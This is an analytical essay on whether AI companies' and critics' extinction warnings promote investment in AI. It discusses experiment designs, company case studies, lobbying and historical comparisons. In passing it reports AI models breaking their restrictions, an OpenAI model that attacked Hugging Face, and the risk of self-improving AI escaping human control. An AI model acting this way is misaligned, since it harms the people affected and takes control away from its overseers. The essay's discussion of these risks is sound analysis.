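Each participant would read one of eight versions of a short text about AI. The versions would cover every combination, from none to all, of three additions: a warning of extinction, a description of what AI will soon be able to do, and a remark that a less careful rival is building it too. Published warnings often combine all three, so readers' reactions to them can't show which part had the effect. By comparing the versions, researchers could separate a reaction to danger from a reaction to a claim about capability or to a rival.

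Participants would then say when they expected AI to be able to do certain tasks, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and whether they expected governments to restrict AI. Each investor would next divide $1,000 among a fund of AI companies, a fund of other companies and cash. One participant in 20, chosen at random, would receive the value of their chosen investments a year later, which would give everyone a reason to answer seriously. Officials could divide an imaginary budget between building AI and testing it.

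If warnings promote AI by making it seem powerful, the extinction warning on its own should make people expect more of AI and invest more in it. If the warning attracts money only when the text also mentions a rival, "better us than them" is the more likely explanation. If investors who read the warning move their money into cash, the warning deters them more than it attracts them.

A common rule of thumb is that each of two groups being compared needs about 16 people divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.2, researchers would need 16 ÷ 0.04, or 400 people with the warning and 400 without it. They could use the same 800 people to test the other two additions. Paying 40 winners would cost about $40,000 if the funds' prices stayed level. Testing whether a rival changes the effect of the warning would take about four times as many people,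 or 3,200, and that many professional investors would be very hard to recruit.

The researchers should also report how much money each participant normally controls, and look at the largest changes as well as the average. Even then, a sample of 800 investors might not include anyone like Musk or Jaan Tallinn, and if it did, their answers would barely change the average.

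## Whether companies and warners act as if warnings sell

Nobody has run that experiment on investors, but AI companies have pitched to investors for years and should know which words bring in money. Executives have reason to repeat warnings and welcome other people's if warnings help raise money, and to play them down and fight the people who give them if they hurt.

Anyone can claim to believe something, so costly signals are better evidence of belief. These are acts that require giving up more than someone who is only pretending would be willing to lose. Suppose that seeming to fear AI would bring a company $10 million worth of goodwill. A company that was only pretending would not cancel a product worth $500 million to get it, so cancelling the product would be convincing evidence that the fear was real. To judge an act, we therefore need to know what the actor gave up and what it got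 in return.

Even an act that requires great sacrifice is evidence only about the person who performs it, because an executive can be sure that warnings attract investors and still be wrong.

### Models too dangerous to release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that had learned to write coherent paragraphs by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would publish only a much smaller version because it worried about malicious uses of the full one.

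The digital-rights group EFF thought the subject deserved a debate, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but questioned in MIT Technology Review "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI released larger versions in May, August and November, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Several outside researchers reproduced all or part of the model in the meantime, and one of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

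Withholding GPT-2 was weak evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory with no products, so it lost no sales and got a great deal of press. Microsoft invested $1 billion five months later, though it had many other reasons to want a partner in AI. But OpenAI eventually gave the model away, which would be odd if withholding it had been a sales campaign.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. The example also proved commercially useful in 2020, when OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, instead of releasing it, and gave preventing misuse as one of its reasons.

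Anthropic had much more to lose when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It judged the model too good at hacking for general release. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

Emily Bender told the BBC that such announcements were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement, and that two months later the company had added some guardrails and was selling Mythos to anyone who would pay.

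The research group Epoch AI tested the charge of exaggeration in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, but they had relied partly on results for an earlier version of Mythos.

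Those benchmarks mostly measure *exploitation*, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at *finding* flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a code library that experts had audited heavily, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

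Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking abilities "aren't just 'hype'". The British government's AI Security Institute also measured an improvement over earlier models, which it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. So Bender was wrong about exploiting flaws but closer to the truth about finding them.

Anthropic's valuation could have risen simply because Mythos was a better model, and the better it was, the less we can learn about warnings from its success. Anthropic was also warning about hackers rather than extinction, and explaining why a hacking model is dangerous is almost the same as describing the product.

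The restricted release probably cost Anthropic less than it seems. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, but its revenue that quarter was still roughly $11.6 billion, and the credits came to less than 1% of that. Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks all got to try the model, and they are the kind of customers Anthropic would want anyway. A company that was only pretending to worry about the risks might have accepted the same cost.

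In mid-June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. David Linthicum, the cloud analyst who had expected the government to intervene, told Fortune that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. If officials acted because Anthropic had described its models as dangerous, the description also lost it customers abroad, which it probably did not plan on.

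OpenAI nevertheless followed a similar course in September. It announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest features at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that business was growing fast while assuring governments that the risks were acceptable. If they have to give such assurances, they evidently don't expect danger to impress everyone.

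### Nine days in June 2026

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed for a share sale. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors and that people could lose control of them. OpenAI filed for its own sale on 8 June, according to Turner's *OpenAI and Anthropic File for IPOs in the Same Week* (2026), and published a plan the same day that discussed slowing AI development. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and a version for the general public, Claude Fable 5.

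Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, called the tension "hard to miss". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered to stop. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed". They also listed an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals.

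How much a company risks by promising a conditional pause depends on how much the pause would hurt it and how likely the condition is to be met. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), most observers thought it nearly impossible that competitors would meet Anthropic's condition soon, so the offer carried almost no risk for the company. Anthropic acknowledged that it could pause alone immediately, but argued that this would accomplish much less because it would only change which company was in front. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was sincere, since an insincere company would make it too.

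Anthropic's article would have worked quite well as an advertisement without any warning about loss of control, because its figures could show buyers of programming tools how capable Claude was. It reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster.

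But the article also includes caveats that a marketing department would probably have cut. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, warned that their most striking productivity figure was almost certainly an overstatement. They added that when a researcher had already chosen a strong next step, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

Critics disagreed about what the companies hoped to gain, but neither Marcus nor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top AI adviser, claimed that investors find danger attractive. Marcus told AFP, in a report carried by The Star, that the talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". On his reading, the companies were trying to calm people, which would make sense only if they thought fear would hurt the IPO. Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win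 rules that would sideline its competitors.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called AI companies' warnings about their own technology "doom trolling". He imagined Ford publishing a glossy report on the possibility that its trucks would burst into flames, then saying it could do nothing while less careful carmakers existed. The comparison makes the companies look absurd, but it also slightly supports their defence that the warnings aren't a sales tactic. No carmaker publishes such reports, and the obvious reason is that it would sell fewer trucks.

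New warnings and new models may arrive together for an innocent reason. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that staff work with models for weeks before the public sees them and receive early data on later ones, so they may be reacting to progress that outsiders can't see. This does not explain why warnings also coincide with the filings, but when a company is preparing a share sale and releasing a model every four to six weeks, as AFP reported, almost anything it publishes will fall close to a filing or a release.

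The bankers selling the shares would know best what investors like to hear. According to The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), they wanted the fearful messaging toned down before the sales. This account is second-hand, but it fits the restrained language that Zvi Mowshowitz complained about in Anthropic's prospectus.

### Executives who see nothing to fear

If fear of extinction sold AI, the heads of the largest technology companies should have been spreading it. A journalist reviewed their statements in a 2024 article on the Effective Altruism Forum, from The Obsolete Newsletter. Nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were then technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current head of a big technology company who said outright that AI could end humanity.

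The others mostly dismissed the idea. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of a murderous AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose chip company Nvidia had grown about eightfold in two years on demand for AI, compared AI to a microwave oven.

Zuckerberg went further in private, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which the newsletter cites. He invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. Zuckerberg had a large business to protect and was spending heavily on AI, and he evidently expected the warnings to hurt the company.

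These men's views are imperfect evidence of what helps a start-up. Huang sells chips across the industry, so he would profit from any investment that warnings attracted, even if he dismissed them. Facebook already had the money it needed in 2014. A small laboratory seeking billions of dollars for a machine nobody has built may benefit more from sounding alarming.

Altman's record can be read to support this. In 2015 he blogged about superhuman AI as a threat to humanity. By November 2023 he did not think everyone would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction. Dario Amodei published a long, hopeful essay the following month, partly because he disliked his reputation as a doomer. The newsletter's author thinks that investors, lawyers and regulators put new pressures on both men as their companies grew. One reader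 replied that Altman had acted as you would expect of someone who used warnings of extinction to raise money and dropped them once safety got in the way of profit.

Ingram's *Anthropic's new Mythos model* repeats a joke by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that Altman got OpenAI to a valuation of $150 billion by announcing that nobody should allow it to build its product. But OpenAI announced a funding round at about that valuation on 2 October 2024, nine days after Altman had published an optimistic essay, "The Intelligence Age". If the warnings helped him raise money, they mostly did so years earlier, when he was courting Musk.

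### Paying to stop the rules

In May 2023, Altman and Demis Hassabis both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which imposed no duties on their companies. Fifteen months later, as California's legislators prepared to vote on SB 1047, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which the center had helped to write and which would have imposed duties. Anthropic was less hostile. It obtained changes to the bill, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

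Since then the industry's fight over such laws has moved into elections. Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs*, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also large donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

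The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that part of the network's plan was to punish lawmakers who push state rules. The network spent more than $8.1 million against its main target, Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million in his favour. Bores came second in the June primary, behind another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

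Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million primary total on this one contest. Afterwards they largely avoided close races, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested seats in the general election. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general election race, $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

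Brockman and the venture capitalists spent money to fight a man who had turned fears about AI into law, so they must have expected such laws to hurt them. It is harder to tell whether the donations from Anthropic's side were a costly signal. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, a trivial sum for a founder of a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. It could have done so because it sincerely wanted regulation or because it hoped to burden its rivals.

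The AI industry may be acting consistently when it warns of extinction and then fights the laws meant to prevent it, though many people see a contradiction. A vague warning can make a company sound powerful and responsible without obliging it to do anything, while a specific rule obliges it to spend money or delay a product.

Suppose that a warning brings a company $100 million in cheaper capital and easier recruitment, and that a strict law would cost it $2 billion. The warning also makes the law somewhat more likely, but the company still profits if the increase is less than 5 percentage points, since 5% of $2 billion is $100 million. The company can then lobby against the law. If $10 million of lobbying lowers the chance of the law by one point, it saves an expected $20 million, so a purely selfish company would both warn and lobby.

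Lobbying against a bill shows only that companies think the bill is expensive, not whether they gain or lose from the warnings behind it. Zuckerberg's request to Musk and the bankers' reported wishes are better evidence because they concern the warnings themselves, and both suggest that the warnings hurt companies.

OpenAI's position in June was close to that of the selfish company in the example, though OpenAI did not oppose every rule. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework built on what the state safety laws have in common. The company may have been sincere in proposing this, but a national framework could also spare it from following fifty different state laws, some of them stricter, which is much the same thing Brockman's donations were meant to achieve.

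Critics disagree about whether fear of AI leads governments to regulate more or less. Sacks mainly blames Anthropic's warnings for a "state regulatory frenzy" that damages start-ups. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an argument that executives' talk of danger holds off regulation. The laws in California, New York and Illinois fit Sacks's view better, although they are mild enough that the institute's contributors could say stricter regulation is still being held off.

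### Warnings in other people's hands

Although a company can choose when to give a warning, it cannot control who uses it later. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. Claims Journal reported the case in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

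A few weeks earlier Rick Claypool, a research director at Public Citizen, had told Sledge that the companies underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems that their makers say will take jobs "and maybe kill us all". His group clearly hopes to use the executives' words to restrain the companies.

The suit may fail, and it did not stop Anthropic from selling its shares the following week. But even a 1% chance of closing a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost its shareholders $15 billion on average. Executives who gave the warnings as advertising would have to weigh that loss against what the advertising earned. They may not have considered this risk in 2023, when the companies were much smaller.

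On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Some were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

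The organisation behind the most famous extinction warning attacked a frontier company when bad publicity could do it the most harm. That would be very strange behaviour if the center were part of the industry's marketing. The statement might still have promoted Anthropic, because an investor with no interest in safety could read that the company was racing to build self-improving AI first and conclude that it had a good chance of winning. The shares rose on their first day of trading, but nobody can tell what effect the statement had.

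### Warners with less to sell

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, and wrote on Twitter that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and had also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he might soon have left anyway. Leaving is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement, but his sacrifice was modest. He did also lose some satisfaction in his career on neural networks, which he said part of him now regretted.

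Jacob Coxon probably gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives and that he did not want to take part, according to *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a discussion among TechCrunch editors. One editor, Anthony Ha, distinguished Coxon from executives who talk about risk, because Coxon had sacrificed his career for his opinion.

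How much Coxon gave up depends partly on his shares. Employees who leave a start-up usually keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest. If he kept some, his warning also risked lowering their value weeks before he could sell them, whereas someone feigning concern would have waited until after the sale.

An Anthropic colleague who leads work on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, responded that the company really did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and he stayed. Staying does not make him insincere, since someone who shares Coxon's fear might remain because they think careful people should work at AI companies. But he is also paid to work there, so outsiders learn less from his decision to stay.

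Some people gave the warning before there was anything to sell. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that they spoke to Amodei before he joined OpenAI and advised him against his push to build ever larger systems. They note that academics, members of Congress and the late Pope have also raised the alarm. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15%.

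Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the companies routinely play down the danger. When Altman testified to Congress in May 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and economic effects among his concerns, but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had written about in 2015. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. If he was using extinction as a sales pitch, the hearing was a chance to make it to a very large audience, and he didn't take it.

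The warners' main reply is that whether executives profit from talking about extinction can affect how far we should trust them, but it doesn't change how a machine will behave. This is right, and it answers people who dismiss the warnings as false because someone benefits from them. But it doesn't address the claim that the warnings promote AI, which would be just as worrying if every warning were true.

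The warners' sincerity also doesn't settle whether their warnings promote investment. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought their concern was usually genuine. The employee is anonymous and hardly neutral, but if the judgement is correct, it would refute the claim that the warnings are a sales technique the warners don't believe. It would not show how listeners respond to the warnings. Musk, for example, seems to have been sincerely afraid of AI in 2015, and his fear helped to start OpenAI.

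Another TechCrunch editor, Kirsten Korosec, argued that companies may be unintentionally showing off their abilities when they describe models that break their restrictions, because nobody worries about losing control of a weak model. Her colleague Sean O'Kane doubted this because he thought the recent incidents, such as the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, looked too messy for publicity and suggested that the companies did not fully understand their own systems. Both could be right, since an accident that embarrassed the company might still impress an investor.

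Sincere warnings could promote AI more than insincere ones. A listener who assumes that Altman is selling something can ignore what he says about the power of his product. Coxon is harder to ignore because he had seen the models as an insider and quit his job over them. His warning gives officials who believe him a better reason to regulate the company, but it also tells investors, from someone with nothing to gain by saying so, that the company's models may be as powerful as it claims.

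## Whether a warning can avoid promoting AI

Jacob Coxon's warning may have impressed investors as well as alarming officials. If every warning does this, people who fear extinction from AI cannot voice that fear without helping to bring extinction closer.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus writes that people who wanted to slow AI down have only sped it up. He says they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity", which made the companies rich and governments covetous. He suspects that their talk also made the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, more aggressive when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. Marcus does not show that Hegseth had heard any warning.

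The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To say that AI could kill everyone is to say that AI could become very powerful.
2. People who believe that AI could become very powerful value it more.
3. So every warning that people believe promotes AI.

Marcus objects mainly to forecasts that AGI is two or three years away. He still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, so he must think some warnings are worth giving.

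### Power that nobody can use

The first premise is true or nearly true. To wipe people out by itself, an AI would have to be able to outwit or overpower them, and one that helped a terrorist do it would still need to be capable in some way. But the premise is about AI that people might build one day, which need not be a product that anyone sells now.

The second premise is weaker, because people pay for power they can direct, not for power alone. An investor in AI profits only if a company can make the system work for customers and collect payment from them.

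In the earlier worked example, an investor who had heard a warning gave AI a 15% chance of returning 50 times the stake, and still wanted to invest more when one in ten of the successes would end in extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a much harsher warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they expect "the end of life on Earth" if the companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything. An investor who believed this would expect nothing from success, so each dollar invested would be worth 0.85 × 0.5, or 42.5 cents, compared with $5.45 before the warning.

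Such an investor might still hope to sell in time, because companies can earn a great deal from weaker systems, and their shares can rise, before anyone builds a deadly one. If the investor expected to sell in time at four times the stake, each dollar invested would be worth about $1.03, just enough to make buying worthwhile. But the sale price would have to be more than 33 times the stake for the investor to be as keen to buy as before the warning.

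The second premise also treats all hearers alike. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, the critics Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer agree that a claim that AI will replace workers is an advertisement, but only to investors and corporate customers, while workers hear it as a threat. An extinction warning divides its audience similarly, since most voters own little of the industry but would share fully in the disaster.

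It therefore doesn't follow that a warning must promote AI. A warning promotes AI among people who accept that it will be powerful and who also expect either to control it or to cash out early. There may be many such people, and they may be rich, but that depends on who hears the warning and what the warner says.

### Asbestos and nuclear power

An industry can shrink because people learn that its products kill. Asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre that builders once used widely, is the clearest documented case. *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey, reports that American industry used a record 803,000 metric tons of the fibre in 1973 and about 50 tons in 2025. Flanagan attributes the decline to concerns about health and legal liability, which led customers to switch to other materials. The United States fully banned imports of the fibre only in May 2024, after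 annual consumption had already fallen to 150 tons in 2023.

The rest of the world reacted more slowly. Health concerns arose in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but world asbestos consumption began to fall only in the 1980s, according to *Worldwide asbestos supply and consumption trends from 1900 to 2000* (Virta, 2003). By 2000 it was 31% of the 1980 level. The world still used about 930,000 tons in 2025, and Russia, China and Kazakhstan each mined at least 250,000 tons. A warning can nearly end an industry in one country while other countries continue it, which is what people who want their own country to win an AI race fear.

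Asbestos is an imperfect comparison for another reason. It resists fire whether or not it causes cancer, so a warning about cancer does not make it sound more useful. AI's usefulness and danger both come from its abilities, so a warning about the danger can also make it sound more useful. Asbestos also had victims who could sue and substitutes that customers could buy. After an extinction, no one would be left to sue, though customers who feared powerful general systems could perhaps switch to specialised ones that do less.

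Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, since the energy that makes a reactor valuable also makes it dangerous. By 1983, American utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 nuclear units, nearly 45% of the commercial capacity they had ordered, at a cost of about $10 billion, according to the electricity industry magazine POWER. In all, American companies have dropped plans for 172 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, more than everything the country has running, retired or still planned, according to Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023).

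It is much harder to say how much of this was due to fear. According to a passage quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine by September 1974, because inflation made it hard to raise money and they expected to sell less electricity. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened more than four years later, in March 1979. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* calls the accident a major setback, but attributes the absence of new construction between 1977 and 2013 largely to construction delays and cheaper power from gas. The association represents the nuclear industry and might prefer that explanation, but the decline did begin before the accident, so fear probably deepened a decline that costs had started.

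Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* suggests that nuclear electricity never fully escaped its military associations. Governments, meanwhile, kept building nuclear weapons because they wanted their destructive power. The danger of AI could likewise put off customers and attract generals. The generals' interest would be mistaken only if no one could direct the AI at a chosen target.

### What a warner can choose

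People who warn about AI can choose how to describe the danger, though not what their audience already believes. The sentences below are invented, and the two in each pair differ in one respect.

| Choice | More likely to promote AI | Less likely to promote AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose skill creates the danger | "Our new model is so capable that we are afraid to release it." | "Any laboratory that builds a system far smarter than people could lose control of it." |
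| Whether the builder can keep control | "AI could end humanity unless careful engineers build it." | "Nobody knows how to control such a system, however careful they are." |
| Whether there is a rival | "If we hesitate, China will build it first." | "It would kill Americans and Chinese people alike, whoever built it." |
| What the hearer should do | "Governments should make AI a priority." | "Governments should forbid anyone to train a more powerful system until inspectors are satisfied that people could control it." |
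| Who speaks | "I run an AI company, and I fear what we are building." | "I own no shares in AI companies, and I fear what they are building." |

A warning can remove the promotion effect altogether only by saying that no builder could control the system, and only among people who believe the whole warning. Those people have no reason to build the system first or to pay someone more careful to build it. Sam Altman took the opposite approach in a February 2023 essay, calling the transition to superintelligence perhaps "the most important – and hopeful, and scary – project in human history" (quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*). His description presents AI as frightening, but also as a project that people can join or fund.

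People can accept a warning's claim that AI could become very powerful without accepting that its makers would fail to control it. A very powerful machine is easy to imagine, while the argument that control would fail is much harder to follow. Shane Legg, Altman and Elon Musk all took the danger seriously and still set out to build AGI. People who warn about AI can make this partial acceptance less common, but can't prevent it, by explaining how control would fail before dwelling on how much the machine could do.

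A specific demand gives investors a reason to fear for their profits, although it does not make AI sound less powerful. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now makes about the largest demand possible. Its *2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) sets out the aim of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Until they agree, MIRI wants governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical arrangements they would need to stop later. In the worked example, an investor who put the chance of such a shutdown above about 26% would want to invest less than before the warning. An investor who thought it would never happen could ignore the demand and still take from the warning that AI is powerful. A demand therefore adds to the deterrent effect in proportion to its chance of success, but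 does not change the promotion effect.

Describing the danger as common to all laboratories reduces promotion without removing it. No single company can boast of the danger as its own, but an impressed investor can still buy shares in several companies, or in the firms that sell them chips. Leaving out the date also reduces promotion without removing it. Marcus is probably right that "soon" excites investors, since it indicates when they can expect returns. But someone who expects AGI within three years and doesn't say so leaves out the main reason to hurry.

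Leaving the rival out of a warning also helps only partly, because listeners can think of one themselves. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious focus groups worried about China, as did an expert in Field's survey. Saying that the winner of an AI race would die too probably helps more, since the "better us than them" argument depends on the winner being better off.

Changing who gives the warning helps least. According to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a cynic might note that Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried kept their names in the press and looked like futurist gurus by predicting an AI apocalypse, though the article allows that both men may have believed it. Even Douglas Rushkoff, who accused the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement of bluffing, told Popular Science, "They mean well. Most of them." A speaker with no product or shares gains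 less from the publicity, but other people still profit from it. Hearers may also find that speaker easier to believe, and an investor who trusts the warning may be more impressed by the technology.

### Silence

Someone who doubts that careful wording is enough could stay silent. MIRI tried something close to this. In November 2018, Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

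The policy covered research findings, not warnings. In the same post, Soares called AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe and invited software engineers to work on the problem. But he wrote that MIRI was not trying to persuade the wider field to take the danger seriously. Many others were already doing that, and he thought MIRI was better at research.

Soares worried that work on controlling AI might show other people how to build it, and used two comparisons to explain why he could not rule this out. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes computers safer to rely on but no faster, so anyone who discovers something like it should publish. Researchers relied on probability theory, however, to develop machine-learning systems that can recognise a cat in a photograph, although the theory cannot do this itself.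 MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would find, or what others might do with it in five or ten years.

Soares's other reasons for secrecy were more practical. Researchers at closed retreats reported thinking more freely when they did not have to check whether each idea was safe to share. He also thought that outsiders would gain little from half-finished ideas and that explaining them took time. He expected secrecy to bring fewer recruits and less scientific feedback and to make it harder to raise money, and he called these drawbacks substantial.

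He feared that readers would learn how to build AI, whereas the critics fear that readers will conclude AI is worth building. A group that kept all its technical results secret could still promote AI whenever it gave an interview.

According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), Soares had concluded by December 2020 that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". The research might have failed in public too, so this doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the newest language models were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It also found the public more receptive than it had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Chuck Schumer, the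 Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum that year by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe.

Lisa, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the change. She wrote in a footnote to the update that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the longer term. She thought technical arguments aimed at government advisers and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. Her approach would probably also promote AI less, because fewer people would hear that AI is powerful, although the company decision-makers among them would be well placed to act on that message.

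MIRI wrote in 2024 that it speaks bluntly because many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave the public a watered-down version, and because no compromise would be enough to prevent extinction. It asked people who had long kept quiet about the danger to reconsider. It also chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it thought others were better at this and the worst abilities would appear too late to demonstrate. This choice probably makes its warnings less useful as advertising, though that was not its reason. In setting out its strategy, MIRI did not discuss whether its message might attract more AI developers.

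If one group stops warning about AI, it can't do much to reduce the hype while others keep talking. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined company websites, writings and interviews by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and *New York Times* articles, and found that chatbot hype grew out of the interaction between these privileged promoters and a media frenzy. Some of the promoters also talk about danger, so his study can't separate fear from enthusiasm. But if independent researchers had kept quiet, all those sources would have remained, and the public would have heard about extinction mainly from executives who offered to prevent it.

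How much harm silence does depends on whether the danger is real. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of extinction from AI is 10%, that an international treaty would halve it, and that a warning makes the treaty 2 percentage points more likely. The warning then lowers the chance of extinction by 2% of 5 points, or 0.1 points. Silence is better only if the extra investment that the warning attracts would raise the chance by more than the warning lowers it, and anyone who recommends silence has to show this. If the real chance is zero, silence does no harm, and any promotion effect is a pure loss to people who did not want more AI.

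Staying silent would have made most sense around 2010, when an introduction at a conference could help DeepMind find its first important investor and no government was likely to discuss a treaty. Late in 2026, one more warning can add very little to investors' interest in companies such as Anthropic, which has just raised more than $90 billion. It may not make a treaty much more likely either, but governments are now at least discussing the subject, so the case for speaking is stronger than it was then.

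### Speaking only of present harms

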